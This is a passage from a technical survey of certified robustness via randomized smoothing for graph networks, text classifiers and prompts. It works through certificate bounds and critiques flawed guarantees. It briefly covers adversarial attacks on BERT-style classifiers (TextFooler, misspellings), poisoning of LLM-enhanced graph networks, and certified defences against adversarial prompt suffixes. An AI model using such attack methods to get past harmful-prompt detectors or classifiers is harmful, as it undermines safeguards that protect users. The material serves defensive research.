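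In a real graph the predictions overlap. The nodes that can influence a prediction form its receptive field, which for a network with two layers contains every node within two steps. Let b_m be the number of changes the attacker makes at node m, and let s_n be the smallest number of changes that the separate certificate for node n fails to cover. The program looks for the attack that leaves the fewest predictions safe:

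minimize the number of nodes n for which Σ b_m < s_n,

where the sum runs over the receptive field of n and all the b_m together can't exceed the attacker's budget. This is an integer program, which can take a long time to solve. Allowing fractional values makes it much faster. The result may then be lower than the true minimum, but it remains a valid guarantee.

If the attacker can add and delete both words and edges, s_n becomes a list of the smallest combinations of these changes that the separate certificate doesn't cover. The program can also limit the number of changes at each node, or the number of nodes that the attacker controls, even if the separate certificates have no such limits.

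On Citeseer, another citation graph, the average number of feature changes that the certificate covers rose from 7 to 351. This doesn't make any individual paper safer, because an attacker can still use every change to target one paper. The certificate gives a minimum number of predictions that stay the same, but doesn't identify which ones. The gain also depends on the graph. If a single paper lies in every receptive field, three changes to that paper could affect all the predictions in the example above.

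Edge additions weaken the method because a new edge can bring distant nodes into a receptive field. The certificate has to include every node that could influence the prediction after some allowed attack. If the attacker can add several edges anywhere, these nodes may make up the whole graph, in which case the collective certificate gains nothing from the receptive fields.

### Less noise nearby and more far away

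In some models, such as transformers and networks that spread information across the whole graph, every node can influence every prediction even without an attack, though most have very little effect. *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2022) calls such models softly local. Its method uses different noise for different predictions, adding little to the parts of the input that matter most for a prediction and more elsewhere.

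Each prediction n then gets a certificate that gives every entry d a weight w_d. For binary data, it covers every attack with

Σ w_d < η,

where the sum runs over the flipped entries. An entry with heavy noise has a small weight, because flipping it does little to the vote. The threshold η depends on the vote share.

The earlier privacy formula gives a simple certificate of this form, with w_d = ln((1 − p_d)/p_d), where p_d is now the flip probability of entry d, and η = −ln(2(1 − p_A)). Suppose a graph has two equally large communities, A and B. To classify nodes in A, the program flips entries in A with probability 0.1 and entries in B with probability 0.3, and it swaps these probabilities for nodes in B. A flip then has a weight of 2.20 in a node's own community and 0.85 in the other. At a vote share p_A of 0.99, η is 3.91, so each prediction can withstand one flip in the node's own community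 or four in the other.

An attacker with three flips can put two or three of them in A and change the predictions there. The predictions in B are then safe, because even one flip in B and two in A have a total weight of only 3.89. The certificate therefore guarantees that at least half of the predictions survive three flips. Certifying each prediction separately would guarantee none, because two flips in a node's own community are enough to remove its certificate. With four flips, the attacker can put two in each community, and the collective guarantee disappears too.

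Uniform noise with p = 0.159 protects all the predictions against two flips at the same vote share, but none against three. So localized noise isn't automatically better at a fixed vote share. Its main advantage is that the base classifier receives the most relevant part of the graph with less noise, which should raise both its accuracy and its vote shares. Schuchardt and colleagues report that the method gave higher accuracy and stronger certificates at the same time, for both node classification and image segmentation (labelling every pixel).

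An integer program finds the worst attack. It is like the one for receptive fields, but uses the weights instead of a fixed list of nodes. The certificate in *Collective Robustness Certificates* is the special case in which entries outside the receptive field have a weight of zero. To keep the calculation manageable, Schuchardt and colleagues group the predictions and the parts of the input, so that each group of predictions shares one noise distribution. Each group still needs its own set of noisy copies, whereas ordinary smoothing can classify all the nodes of a graph from the same set.

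## Words, sequences and other categorical inputs

An edge is either present or absent, but many discrete inputs have more than two possible values. A chemical bond can be single, double or triple, a colour value has 256 levels, and a word can be any of tens of thousands. Texts and computer programs also vary in length, so an attacker can insert or delete items as well as change them.

### Replacing one value with another

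Bit-flip noise extends to entries with K possible values. The program keeps each entry with probability 1 − p and changes it to each of the other K − 1 values with probability p/(K − 1). Lee and colleagues introduced the noise in this general form, and bit flips are the case K = 2.

With two values, a noisy copy agrees at every attacked entry with either the clean input or the attacked one. With more values it may agree with neither, and such an entry is no evidence either way, because it is equally likely under both inputs. Suppose i of the attacked entries agree with the clean input and j agree with the attacked one. The likelihood ratio is then

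((1 − p)(K − 1)/p)^(i − j).

For r changes, i − j can take any value from −r to r, so there are 2r + 1 groups. The worst classifier fills them in decreasing order of the ratio, as it does for binary data.

In their ImageNet experiment, Bojchevski and colleagues used p = 0.8 and K = 256, so four out of five colour values in each noisy photograph were random. The table lists the certified accuracies given earlier next to the vote share that the two-class rule requires at this noise level.

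| Colour values changed | Vote share needed | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.697 | 54% |
| 3 | 0.979 | 34% |
| 5 | 0.9962 | 24% |
| 7 | 0.9986 | 18% |

Bojchevski and colleagues also give a version with separate probabilities for zeros and for all other values. It has three budgets. For a molecule, these would count the bonds an attacker adds, the bonds they remove and the bonds they change to another type. The number of groups is then at most (r + 1)², which is still small.

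Replacement noise ignores any numerical distance between values. For colours, this discards useful information. Levels 100 and 101 look almost the same, but the certificate counts a change between them the same as a change from black to white. Words have no such distance. A program may store "dreadful" as 4,211 and "dress" as 4,212, but the difference of 1 reflects only their places in the dictionary. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point about the bytes of a program file. Adding −0.09 to a byte gives something that isn't a byte, which the paper calls a "type mismatch".

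Uniform replacement works badly for text. With a vocabulary of 30,000 words and p = 0.8, four words in five become random words, and the attacker's chosen word almost never appears by chance, so even a unanimous vote over 100,000 copies certifies robustness to only three changed words. Hiding 80% of the words has the same limit but leaves the genuine words identifiable. Methods for text therefore either restrict replacements to similar words or hide words.

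### Random synonyms

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) considers an attacker who may replace every word of a text at once, but only with synonyms from a fixed table. The paper builds this table from GloVe word vectors, which place words with similar uses close together. Two words count as synonyms if their vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8.

The noise replaces each word with a random member of its perturbation set, which contains the word's synonyms, their synonyms and so on, up to the 100 words nearest to the original. If the attacker swaps "good" for "fine", the noise draws from the set for "fine" instead. Suppose the two sets share 90 of their 100 words. The two noise distributions then have 90% of their probability in common, so this swap can lower the vote share by at most 0.1.

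For a whole text, the program finds the smallest overlap that any allowed swap can produce at each word and multiplies these overlaps together. The attack can lower the vote share by at most 1 minus the product. Ten words with an overlap of 0.95 give a product of 0.60, so the vote share must exceed 0.90 to be sure of staying above one half. With twenty such words the product is 0.36, and no vote share is high enough.

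Film reviews contain many more than twenty words, so most of the overlaps in a certified review must be exactly 1. This happens when a whole chain of synonyms contains no more than 100 words, because every word in the chain then has the same perturbation set. The attacker's swap has no effect on the noise, and the classifier in effect learns only which chain the word belongs to. The results on IMDB, a collection of film reviews, fit this explanation:

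| Largest perturbation set | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 words | 88.5% | 65.6% |
| 50 words | 88.5% | 77.3% |
| 100 words | 88.1% | 81.2% |
| 250 words | 84.8% | 80.0% |
| 1,000 words | 67.5% | 65.1% |

In the last row, almost every correct prediction has a certificate, but accuracy is much lower. The largest sets probably connect words with quite different meanings.

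The results in the table are for a small convolutional network, on which the best earlier method reached a certified accuracy of 79.7%. That method, interval bound propagation, tracks a range of possible values through every layer, so it is hard to apply to large models. SAFER needs only the model's answers, so it also works with BERT, a large pretrained language model. Ye and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 87.35% with BERT, while a published attack reduced the accuracy of ordinary BERT from 91% to 20.1%. Most of the improvement on IMDB therefore comes from using a better model. On Amazon reviews, the certified accuracy was only 24.9%, though the best earlier method reached 14.0%.

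The guarantee covers only substitutions listed in the synonym table, so an attacker who uses a word outside it, or misspells a word, may still change the prediction.

### Random masking

Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, drop the synonym table. Some attackers generate synonyms with a language model as they go, and others write "fo0tball" for "football", so the defender can't list the possible replacements in advance. Their method, RanMASK, replaces a random selection of the words with a mask symbol. BERT and similar models suit this noise because they were trained to fill in masked words.

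The certificate covers any change to a limited number of words, including misspellings, as long as the text's word count stays the same. The table gives results for two tasks: classifying news texts by topic (AG News) and deciding whether sentences from film reviews are positive (SST2). The last column gives the number of changed words that the certificate covers for at least half of the texts.

| Data set | Words masked | Accuracy without attack | Median certificate |
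|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 40% | 96.2% | 1 |
| AG News | 90% | 91.1% | 5 |
| AG News | 95% | 85.8% | 5 |
| SST2 | 30% | 92.4% | 1 |
| SST2 | 70% | 83.3% | 2 |
| SST2 | 90% | 49.6% | none |

A news text contains many clues to its topic, so the few words left after masking are often enough to identify it. A short review, however, may express its opinion in a single word such as "love", and masking more than half of the text hides that word in most copies.

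These medians may be too high, because the certificate departs from the ablation bound in a questionable way. If Δ is the chance that a copy shows at least one attacked word, the ablation bound requires p_A − Δ > 1/2. Zeng and colleagues require only

p_A − β · Δ > 1/2,

where β is the share of those copies that voted for the winning class before the attack. This is correct if β belongs to the words that the attacker actually changes. But Zeng and colleagues estimate β by averaging over random sets of words, find that it is close to the vote share, and then use the vote share in its place. An attacker doesn't choose words at random.

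Suppose a ten-word review contains the word "wonderful", and each copy shows three of the ten words. The 30% of copies that show "wonderful" all vote positive, and the other copies add 45 percentage points, for a vote share of 0.75. Under the approximation, the vote share after one change is at least 0.75 − 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.525, so the review gets a certificate. But if the attacker misspells "wonderful", the classifier may change its answer on every copy that shows the word, which would reduce the vote share to 0.45.

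The error shrinks as the vote share approaches 1. For a news text of 44 words with four visible, certifying five changes requires a vote share of 0.83 under the approximation and 0.89 under the ablation bound.

Zeng and colleagues also tested the method against actual attacks. On AG News, an attack called TextFooler reduced the accuracy of an ordinary RoBERTa model, a relative of BERT, to 15.8%. Smoothing raised this to 55.1% with a majority vote and to 42.7% when the program averaged the model's scores. Zeng and colleagues point out that a majority vote can mislead attacks that search by tracking changes in the scores. *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (2023), whose method is called RSMI, found that random masking became easier to attack as the number of masked copies grew. It likewise attributes most of the masking's apparent robustness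 to confusing the attack. *RobustMask* (2025) later applied random masking to models that rank texts.

### Random deletion

Counting changed positions fails when the length of the input can change. Moving the first letter of "stone" to the end gives "tones", which differs in all five positions even though both words contain "tone". Edit distance measures such changes better. It is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into the other, which is two in this example.

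Huang and colleagues' method, RS-Del, deletes each element with probability p_del and closes the gaps. Different deletions can leave the same sequence. For example, there are three ways to cut "banana" down to "an". In a long file the number of ways is enormous, so the program can't sort the noisy copies by likelihood ratio. Huang and colleagues instead compare the two inputs through their longest common subsequence, the longest sequence that deletions can produce from both.

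Suppose p_del = 0.8 and a class receives 0.99 of the vote for "stone". The words "stone" and "tones" share the subsequence "tone", and each has an extra "s". The noise deletes that "s" with probability 0.8, leaving a noisy copy of "tone" in both cases. Only 20% of the noisy copies of "stone" keep the "s", so copies without it must contribute at least 0.99 − 0.20 = 0.79 of the vote. Those copies are equally likely for "tones", so the class also receives at least 0.79 of the vote there.

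The same reasoning covers each kind of edit:

- An insertion turns "stone" into "stones". The noise removes the new "s" with probability 0.8 and leaves a noisy copy of "stone", so the class keeps at least 0.8 × 0.99 = 0.792.
- A deletion turns "stone" into "tone". The copies of "stone" without the "s" are 80% of the total, and the class wins at least 0.79/0.80 = 0.988 of them, so it keeps at least that share.
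- A substitution turns "stone" into "shone". Both contain "sone", and the noise has to delete the "t" from one and the "h" from the other. This again leaves at least 0.79.

The noise can therefore use deletions alone, without insertions or substitutions, because it only has to make noisy copies of similar inputs overlap. Deletion also shortens the input, so each run of the base classifier takes less compute.

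In general, the share that the class keeps follows the formula for noise that only deletes edges, with p_del in the place of p_minus and insertions in the place of added edges. A substitution counts as one deletion and one insertion. At a vote share of 0.99 the certificate covers:

| Deletion probability | Insertions only | Deletions only | Any mixture, including substitutions |
|---|---|---|---|
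| 0.8 | 3 | 17 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 6 | 37 | 6 |
| 0.99 | 67 | 389 | 66 |

Huang and colleagues tested the method on malware detection, where attackers insert or alter bytes in a harmful program until a detector classifies it as harmless. They report a certified accuracy of 91% at an edit distance of 128 bytes for MalConv, a neural network that classifies raw bytes. Certifying each file took about a thousand runs of the network, whereas checking every possible edit would take more than 10³⁰⁸.

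With the usual threshold of one half, covering 128 substitutions requires a deletion probability of at least 0.9946, even if the winning class gets every vote. A million-byte file would keep only about 5,400 bytes. If the detector is still this accurate, the evidence of malware must be spread widely through the files.

For malware detection, the method can delete whole machine instructions instead of single bytes, so that the radius counts instructions. The user can also lower the share of votes needed to call a file malicious, which makes malicious verdicts harder to overturn and harmless verdicts easier to overturn. This trade-off is sensible because few attackers want to get harmless files blocked.

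### Gaussian noise on word vectors

Neural networks for text first turn each word into a list of real numbers, called its embedding, so Gaussian noise is well defined there. Text-CRS, a framework for certifying text classifiers, adds Gaussian noise to the embeddings, and the usual radius σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A) applies.

This radius is a distance between vectors, so it has to be converted into a number of words that an attacker can replace. The conversion is exact for an adjacency matrix because every flip has length 1, but replacing a word moves its vector by a distance that depends on both words. With σ = 1 and a vote share of 0.99, the squared distances of all the replacements must sum to less than 5.4. The certificate therefore covers up to five replacements at a distance of 1 or two at a distance of 1.5, but not even one at a distance of 3.

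To express the guarantee as a number of words, the user has to assume the largest distance among all allowed replacements, so one distant synonym weakens the guarantee for every word. If the attacker can use the whole vocabulary, the user has to assume the distance between the two words in it that are furthest apart.

Distance between vectors is also an imperfect measure of similarity in meaning. Ye and colleagues had to adjust the GloVe vectors to keep words with opposite meanings apart. Without such an adjustment, the certificate may cover a change from "good" to "bad", which should change the answer.

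Insertions are worse because a new word at the start shifts every later word by one position, which changes every vector in the text and can make the total distance very large. A misspelling can have a similar effect in models that split words into pieces, because "fo0tball" may produce more pieces than "football" and shift everything after it.

The program could replace each noisy vector with the nearest word in the vocabulary. The rounding argument for edges applies too, so the resulting discrete certificate would be at least as strong at the same vote share. But the probability of replacing one word with another would depend on where all the vectors lie, which makes the calculation much harder than for synonym sets or masks.

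### Prompts for language models

Smoothing needs answers that can be counted. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) names this as the first obstacle for models that generate text, since the theory covers only classification. Two answers to the same prompt rarely match word for word, so a vote only makes sense once they have been sorted into classes such as "refuses" and "complies". The second obstacle is the computation needed to run a large model tens or hundreds of thousands of times for each input. The paper studies how the radius depends on the number of samples, but its certificates cover noise in images, and it leaves changes to the text for future work.

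Prompts are also short compared with program files. If an attacker scatters 20 extra tokens (words or parts of words) through a 50-token prompt, random deletion needs p_del above 0.966 to cover them, even with a unanimous vote. An average copy would then keep fewer than two of the original tokens. *AdaptDel* (2025) proposes replacing the fixed deletion rate with an adaptable one.

A guarantee is easier to obtain if all the added tokens come at the end. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a 2023 defence that deletes tokens and can certify robustness to very long suffixes. Its certified accuracy is closely tied to the harmful-prompt detector's performance on the original text. The paper also mentions a defence that randomly changes single characters of the prompt but gives no certificate for any particular input, so a user can't tell which prompts it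 protects.

Other recent work keeps to classification and combines the schemes for text. *CluCERT* (2025) masks random words and fills the gaps with words of similar meaning. Unlike masking alone, this keeps the sentences readable.

### Deleting examples instead of words

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) applies random deletion to the set of examples that researchers use to find a circuit, a part of a neural network that accounts for a particular behaviour, such as recognizing crocodiles. Researchers run a search algorithm on these examples, but adding or replacing a few of them can change the circuit it finds.

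Anani and colleagues treat the set of examples as a sequence and use RS-Del, with one example in the place of one byte. They delete random examples, run the search on what remains, and repeat this many times. Each run votes on every component of the network. A component is certified as part of the circuit if its share of the votes exceeds a threshold τ, and certified as outside it if the share against it exceeds τ. Otherwise the method abstains. The radius is

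r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p_del⌋.

With p_del = 0.9 and τ = 0.95, it covers five insertions, deletions or substitutions of examples.

Their theorem states that a certified decision stays the same within this radius, but the formula supports a slightly weaker claim. If 96% of the votes place a component in the circuit, five substitutions could reduce that share to 55%. That is still a majority, so the component can't switch from inside the circuit to outside it. But 55% is below the 95% threshold, so the method might abstain on the altered data.

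On GPT-2 Small, an early language model, the certified circuits had up to 80% fewer connections than ordinary ones and were at least as accurate. The guarantee covers only changes to the researchers' examples, so it does not protect against a user who alters a prompt.

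## What the certificates deliver in practice

A certificate against edge flips is useful only if the prediction is correct and the classifier still uses the edges. A classifier that ignores the edges withstands every flip without any smoothing. Papers often report certified accuracy without comparing it to the accuracy of such a classifier, so readers can't tell whether the certified classifier uses the edges.

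### Fifteen flips on Cora

Wang and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 0.55 on Cora when the attacker can flip five edges, 0.50 for ten flips and 0.49 for fifteen. Cora is closely related to Cora-ML and has 2,708 papers and 5,429 links. The experiment used a graph convolutional network, 50,000 noisy copies and 100 test papers. Both the attacker and the noise could change only the target paper's links, which form one row of the adjacency matrix.

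The row has 2,707 entries, and on average only four of them are links. By default, Wang and colleagues keep each entry with probability 0.7 and flip it otherwise. If these results used that setting, the noise added about 811 false links to the average paper's row and kept 2.8 of the real ones, so about one in 290 of the resulting links was a real citation.

At this noise level, the two-class rule requires a vote share of 0.971 to certify five flips, 0.9945 for ten and 0.9994 for fifteen. Going from ten flips to fifteen cuts the share of votes that may go to the other class from 0.0055 to 0.0006, yet certified accuracy falls by only 0.01, or one paper out of 100. Nearly all the papers certified at ten flips must therefore have had almost unanimous votes, even though nearly all their links were random, so their predictions can hardly have depended on which links the noise drew.

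Suppose a paper has four links and a certified radius of at least four. The certificate covers an attack that deletes all four links, so the smoothed classifier gives the same answer with no citations as with the real ones. This holds for every paper whose certified radius is at least its number of links. For such papers, certified accuracy can't be higher than the smoothed classifier's accuracy with all their citations removed.

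### The features-only baseline

The natural baseline is a network that ignores edges and uses only the words in each paper, so its certified accuracy equals its ordinary accuracy at every radius. A smoothed graph network is worth the extra computation only at radii where its certified accuracy is higher than this baseline's.

Wang and colleagues don't report results for a network that uses only the words in each paper. Their results for a keep probability of 0.5 are the closest substitute, because the noisy links then contain no information about the real ones. But that classifier is still a graph network that receives about 1,350 random links per paper, and a network built for words alone might do much better.

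The networks from Gosch and colleagues that ignore edges reached 74% on Cora-ML, well above 55%. However, they were trained on 843 labelled papers, while Wang and colleagues used 140, or 20 per topic. With so few labels, a network that ignores edges would probably fall short of 74%, so we can't tell from the published figures whether smoothing helped on Cora.

On MUTAG, where each compound belongs to one of two classes, Wang and colleagues report certified accuracies of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.40 at five, ten and fifteen flips. A classifier that always predicts the more common class would have a higher certified accuracy at all three radii, because it is right at least half the time and no attack can change its prediction. The test set contains only about 19 compounds, so the figures are uncertain.

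A model can also seem robust because it has memorized the graph. In many node classification experiments, the training graph already includes the test nodes and their edges. A model could store that clean graph and ignore any later changes to it, which would make it perfectly robust on those nodes without showing how robust it is on new ones. *AuditVotes* (Lai, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) and *EvA* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2025) avoid this by testing on nodes that were not in the training graph.

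### Accuracy under heavy noise

Lai and colleagues report that a smoothed graph classifier's accuracy already falls below 50% at p_plus = 0.1, even without an attack. On Cora-ML, this setting adds about 280 false neighbours to each paper. They also note that the base classifier's answer often varies from one noisy copy to the next, so even a correct prediction may have too small a majority for a useful certificate.

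Their main test of edge additions uses p_plus = 0.2 and p_minus = 0.6. At these settings, an ordinary smoothed GCN classifies 14.0% of the Cora-ML test papers correctly, about the same as random guessing among seven topics. Its certified accuracy is also 14.0% at five, ten and twenty added edges. The network probably assigns every paper to the same topic, like the constant classifier that Cullen and colleagues warn about. On PubMed, the noisy graphs were too dense to fit in memory.

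AuditVotes, the proposed remedy, cleans each noisy graph before passing it to the base classifier. It scores how similar each pair of papers is, using only their words, then removes links between dissimilar papers and adds links between similar ones. It removes as many links as the noise is expected to have added, and adds as many as the noise is expected to have deleted. The best version, SimAug, learns from the training graph which words make a citation likely. The cleaning step counts as part of the base classifier, so the usual certificate still applies.

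The table shows certified accuracy on Cora-ML in per cent. The rows for deletions use p_plus = 0 and p_minus = 0.8.

| Attack | Model | 0 flips | 5 flips | 10 flips | 20 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edges added | Smoothed GCN | 14.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Edges added | With SimAug | 75.0 | 72.7 | 71.9 | 71.2 |
| Edges deleted | Smoothed GCN | 78.1 | 65.1 | 54.9 | 48.8 |
| Edges deleted | With SimAug | 79.3 | 70.4 | 66.0 | 61.4 |

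The cleaning itself takes little computing time. With it, training and certification took about nine minutes in total, slightly less than without cleaning, because the cleaned graphs are sparser.

The improvement for added edges is very large, but it may depend little on the citations of the papers being tested. Lai and colleagues measure homophily, the tendency of linked papers to share a topic, on a scale from 0 to 1. It is 0.85 in the original graph, 0.17 after the noise and 0.92 after SimAug. The cleaned graph is therefore to a large extent a new graph that links papers with similar words, rather than simply a restored citation graph. On PubMed, certified accuracy is 80.0% at every radius from zero to twenty additions. A classifier that ignored the observed edges would also have constant certified accuracy across these radii.

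The fair comparison, as with the links that Gosch and colleagues add, is a network that gets the similarity-based links but no citations. The main experiments don't include such a network, so they can't show how much the observed citations contribute.

#### Discarding uncertain votes

AuditVotes can also discard votes in which the base classifier has low confidence. Lai and colleagues then calculate the vote share among the remaining votes and apply the usual certificate to it. This isn't valid in general, because an attack can change which votes remain.

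With a flip probability of 0.159, a vote share of 0.99 is normally enough to certify a prediction against two flips. Suppose the classifier is confident of the true topic in 70% of the copies that match the clean graph at both attacked entries, and confident of a wrong topic in 20% of the copies that match the attacked graph at both. It is uncertain about all other copies, so their votes are discarded. The true topic then gets 99% of the remaining votes on the clean graph, but the wrong topic gets 89% on the attacked graph. The theorem in *AuditVotes* would certify this prediction, although two flips overturn it.

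A valid certificate would count the discarded votes in the total without assigning them to any class. The true topic then has 49.5% of the votes and the wrong one 0.5%, which is enough to certify one flip. The table omits the results with this filter because they may be too high. For added edges, the filter raises certified accuracy at twenty additions only from 71.2% to 71.3%.

### The cost of sampling

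Even a perfectly stable classifier needs many noisy copies to prove that it is stable. If the true vote share is p, then N votes in a row go to the winning class with probability p^N. A unanimous vote therefore supports a lower bound of at most

p_A = α^(1/N).

With α = 0.001 and typical sample sizes, the bound for a unanimous vote ranges from 0.9993 for 10,000 copies to 0.999993 for a million. Wang and colleagues use 10,000 copies by default, but they divide α among the seven topics of Cora, which lowers the bound to 0.9991. That is below the 0.9994 needed to certify fifteen flips at a keep probability of 0.7. With 50,000 copies, a certificate becomes possible if no more than about a dozen votes go to other topics.

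Less noise makes each copy easier to classify but requires more copies. The table shows how many unanimous votes the two-class rule needs when α = 0.001.

| Flips certified | p = 0.01 | p = 0.159 | p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,400 | 70 | 29 |
| 2 | 135,000 | 390 | 66 |
| 3 | 13.4 million | 2,100 | 70 |

At p = 0.01, certifying each additional flip takes 99 times as many copies. The amount of sampling required therefore limits the guarantee most severely at the low noise levels that sparse graphs need.

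#### Proxy certificates

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, replace most of this sampling with a test that runs the model once on a noisy copy of the input and approves the prediction if the model's confidence exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, they first run the full certification procedure on a few hundred unlabelled inputs. Only inputs that fail this procedure can be falsely approved, so they choose a threshold at which the test rarely approves those inputs.

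The threshold also has to account for attacks that raise the model's confidence. With Gaussian noise of σ = 0.5, an attack of length 0.14 can raise an approval rate from 2.7% to 5%, so the program has to aim for 2.7% on clean inputs to keep false approvals at or below 5%. For an attack of length 0.75, the target falls to 0.08%. A calibration set of 500 inputs is too small to establish a rate that low, so the standard version of the method has no results for attacks of that length.

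On ImageNet, the full method certified 70.1% of the images at radius 0.14 with 2,000 model runs per image. The proxy approved 56.1% with 51 runs per image, 50 to choose the class and one to decide whether to approve. At radius 0.5, the full method certified 54.7% and the proxy approved 29.0%. Running the full method whenever the proxy does not approve an image raises the share approved at radius 0.14 to 72.4%, but takes an average of 829 runs per image.

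The method also works for discrete noise. When an attacker can insert three tokens into a news text, the full certificate covered 61.8% of the texts and the proxy covered 23.9%.

The saving comes with a weaker guarantee. On average, at most 5% of future inputs receive approval even though an attack has changed their prediction. This average gives little assurance about any particular input, which matters if an attacker targets one account or one paper. Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest uses that can tolerate these errors, such as auditing large data sets.

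The experiments cover images and text. A proxy would probably save less in node classification, because the same noisy copies of a graph are already used for every node. It would help more with collections of separate graphs, or with a graph that changes often.

#### Quantum computation

Wollschläger and colleagues propose a quantum algorithm that represents all noisy copies of an input at once, as a superposition weighted by their probabilities. It then estimates the vote share with quantum amplitude estimation. In theory, if ordinary sampling needs N runs of the base classifier to estimate the share to a given accuracy, the quantum algorithm needs a number proportional to √N.

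The evidence so far comes from simulations on an ordinary computer. The inputs were graphs with six nodes, images in which noise could affect 17 pixels, and film reviews with 8 to 10 removable words. A six-node graph has 15 pairs of nodes and therefore 32,768 possible noisy copies, few enough that Wollschläger and colleagues checked them all to obtain exact vote shares for comparison.

In the test on images, the quantum method's error was still larger than that of ordinary sampling, but it fell faster as the number of runs grew. The simulations used a table of answers computed in advance instead of running the classifiers as quantum programs. A real application would have to run the whole graph network on a quantum computer, with one quantum bit for each pair of nodes, which comes to nearly four million for the Cora-ML input alone.

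### Attacks and certificates

A certificate gives a lower bound on the number of flips needed to make a model fail, and a successful attack gives an upper bound. The true number lies between them, and a better attack can narrow the gap by lowering the upper bound.

EvA is one such attack. It starts with random sets of edge flips, keeps the most damaging ones, combines them and makes random changes. Most earlier attacks follow gradients, which estimate the effect of a slight change to one edge and can be inaccurate when several whole edges are flipped together. EvA needs only the model's outputs. On average, it reduced accuracy by about 11% more than the best earlier attack. In a test on Cora-ML that targeted each paper separately with up to ten flips, the earlier attack failed to change 16 predictions, while EvA failed to change two.

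Because EvA's search doesn't need gradients, Akhondzadeh and colleagues can also use it to attack the certificates. They used it to minimize the number of Cora-ML papers certified against three deletions, with a smoothed model using p_plus = 0.001 and p_minus = 0.4. The number of edges the attacker could change was limited to 5% of the number the attacked papers have. The attack lowered certified accuracy below the accuracy of a features-only network but left the smoothed model's ordinary accuracy unchanged.

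The attack doesn't disprove any certificate, because its total budget is far larger than three flips. It makes votes less one-sided. Certifying three deletions at this noise level requires a vote share of 0.968, so an attacker who lowers a share from 0.98 to 0.95 removes the certificate without changing the prediction. Akhondzadeh and colleagues point out that checking accuracy on a set of labelled papers would not reveal such an attack. A user who trusts only certified predictions would still notice that many certificates had disappeared.

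Smoothed models often withstand attacks far better than their certificates guarantee. Lai and colleagues let Nettack change up to five edges for each of 30 target papers in Cora-ML. An ordinary GCN's accuracy fell from 98.9% to 15.3%. A smoothed GCN stayed at 66.7% however many edges Nettack changed, and a smoothed GCN with SimAug stayed at 96.7%. An attack that accounted for the noise and the word similarities might do more damage.

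Better text features may also make graph networks more robust without any certificate. In *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?*, Ma, Wang and Yan (2026) tested 24 models that combine three graph networks with eight ways of turning text into features, all using large or small language models. Under attacks that changed the edges or texts before training, these models were more accurate than a baseline with simple word features and lost a smaller share of their accuracy. The advantage was largest under heavy attack.

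Ma and colleagues also included a data set released after many of the language models, so its answers were unlikely to be in their training data. They conclude that leaked answers don't explain the gains in general. Their results concern poisoning and give no guarantee against stronger attacks, so they can't be compared directly with certified accuracies. But features that describe a paper's topic more accurately should also improve a network that uses no edges. As text features improve, a certified graph network will have to meet a higher standard to justify using the graph.

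### Whether a flip budget captures meaning

All these certificates assume that the right answer stays the same within the budget. Wollschläger and colleagues remark that deciding whether two inputs mean the same thing is itself the classification task. Counting flips is an imperfect substitute for that judgement, since a few flips can change an input's meaning and many flips can preserve it.

In their own graph experiment, for example, the task is to decide whether a graph contains four nodes that are all linked to one another. If four nodes have five of their six possible links, adding the missing one changes the correct answer from "no" to "yes". A certificate that the prediction stays "no" after that addition guarantees a mistake. If a graph already contains such a group, adding links never changes the correct answer, so the certificate should cover any number of additions.

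In a citation graph, a paper's correct label can depend on where its links came from. Suppose there are two topics, A and B, four in five citations stay within a topic, and a paper's words make A ten times as likely as B. With four links to papers on A, the odds for A are 10 × 4⁴, or 2,560 to 1. Each additional link to a paper on B divides those odds by four, so after six such links B is more likely.

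A good classifier should now answer B if the six links are genuine citations, but the paper is still about A if an attacker invented them. The classifier receives the same graph in both cases, so no rule based on the graph alone can always be right. In 2023, Gosch and colleagues argued that a few flips can change a node's true class, so keeping the prediction unchanged is the wrong goal for some attacks within the usual budgets.

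A budget for the whole graph makes this more likely, because the attacker can spend all of it on one node. Akhondzadeh and colleagues note that such an attack may more than double a node's number of links. They therefore also test attacks under a local limit, which lets a node's number of links grow by at most half, or by two links for an average paper in Cora-ML. By that standard, a certificate against two or three changes to a paper's links is valuable, and one against fifteen covers many graphs in which the paper's citations no longer mean the same thing.

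Many harmless changes are too large for any realistic certificate to cover. A new survey article that cites 50 papers adds 50 edges to a citation graph without changing the topic of any cited paper. A certificate for five flips doesn't cover this change, although a good classifier would still label the papers correctly.

Cullen and colleagues' criticism therefore applies especially strongly to graphs. A large radius can protect a wrong prediction or a classifier that ignores the edges, and it may also cover graphs whose correct answers differ. Certified accuracy and a features-only baseline don't reveal that last problem, because deciding which changes preserve the correct answer requires knowledge of the application.

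Certificates remain useful because better attacks such as EvA keep appearing. A valid certificate for one or two flips remains true whatever attack comes next. Users can also see from missing certificates which predictions to check by other means.
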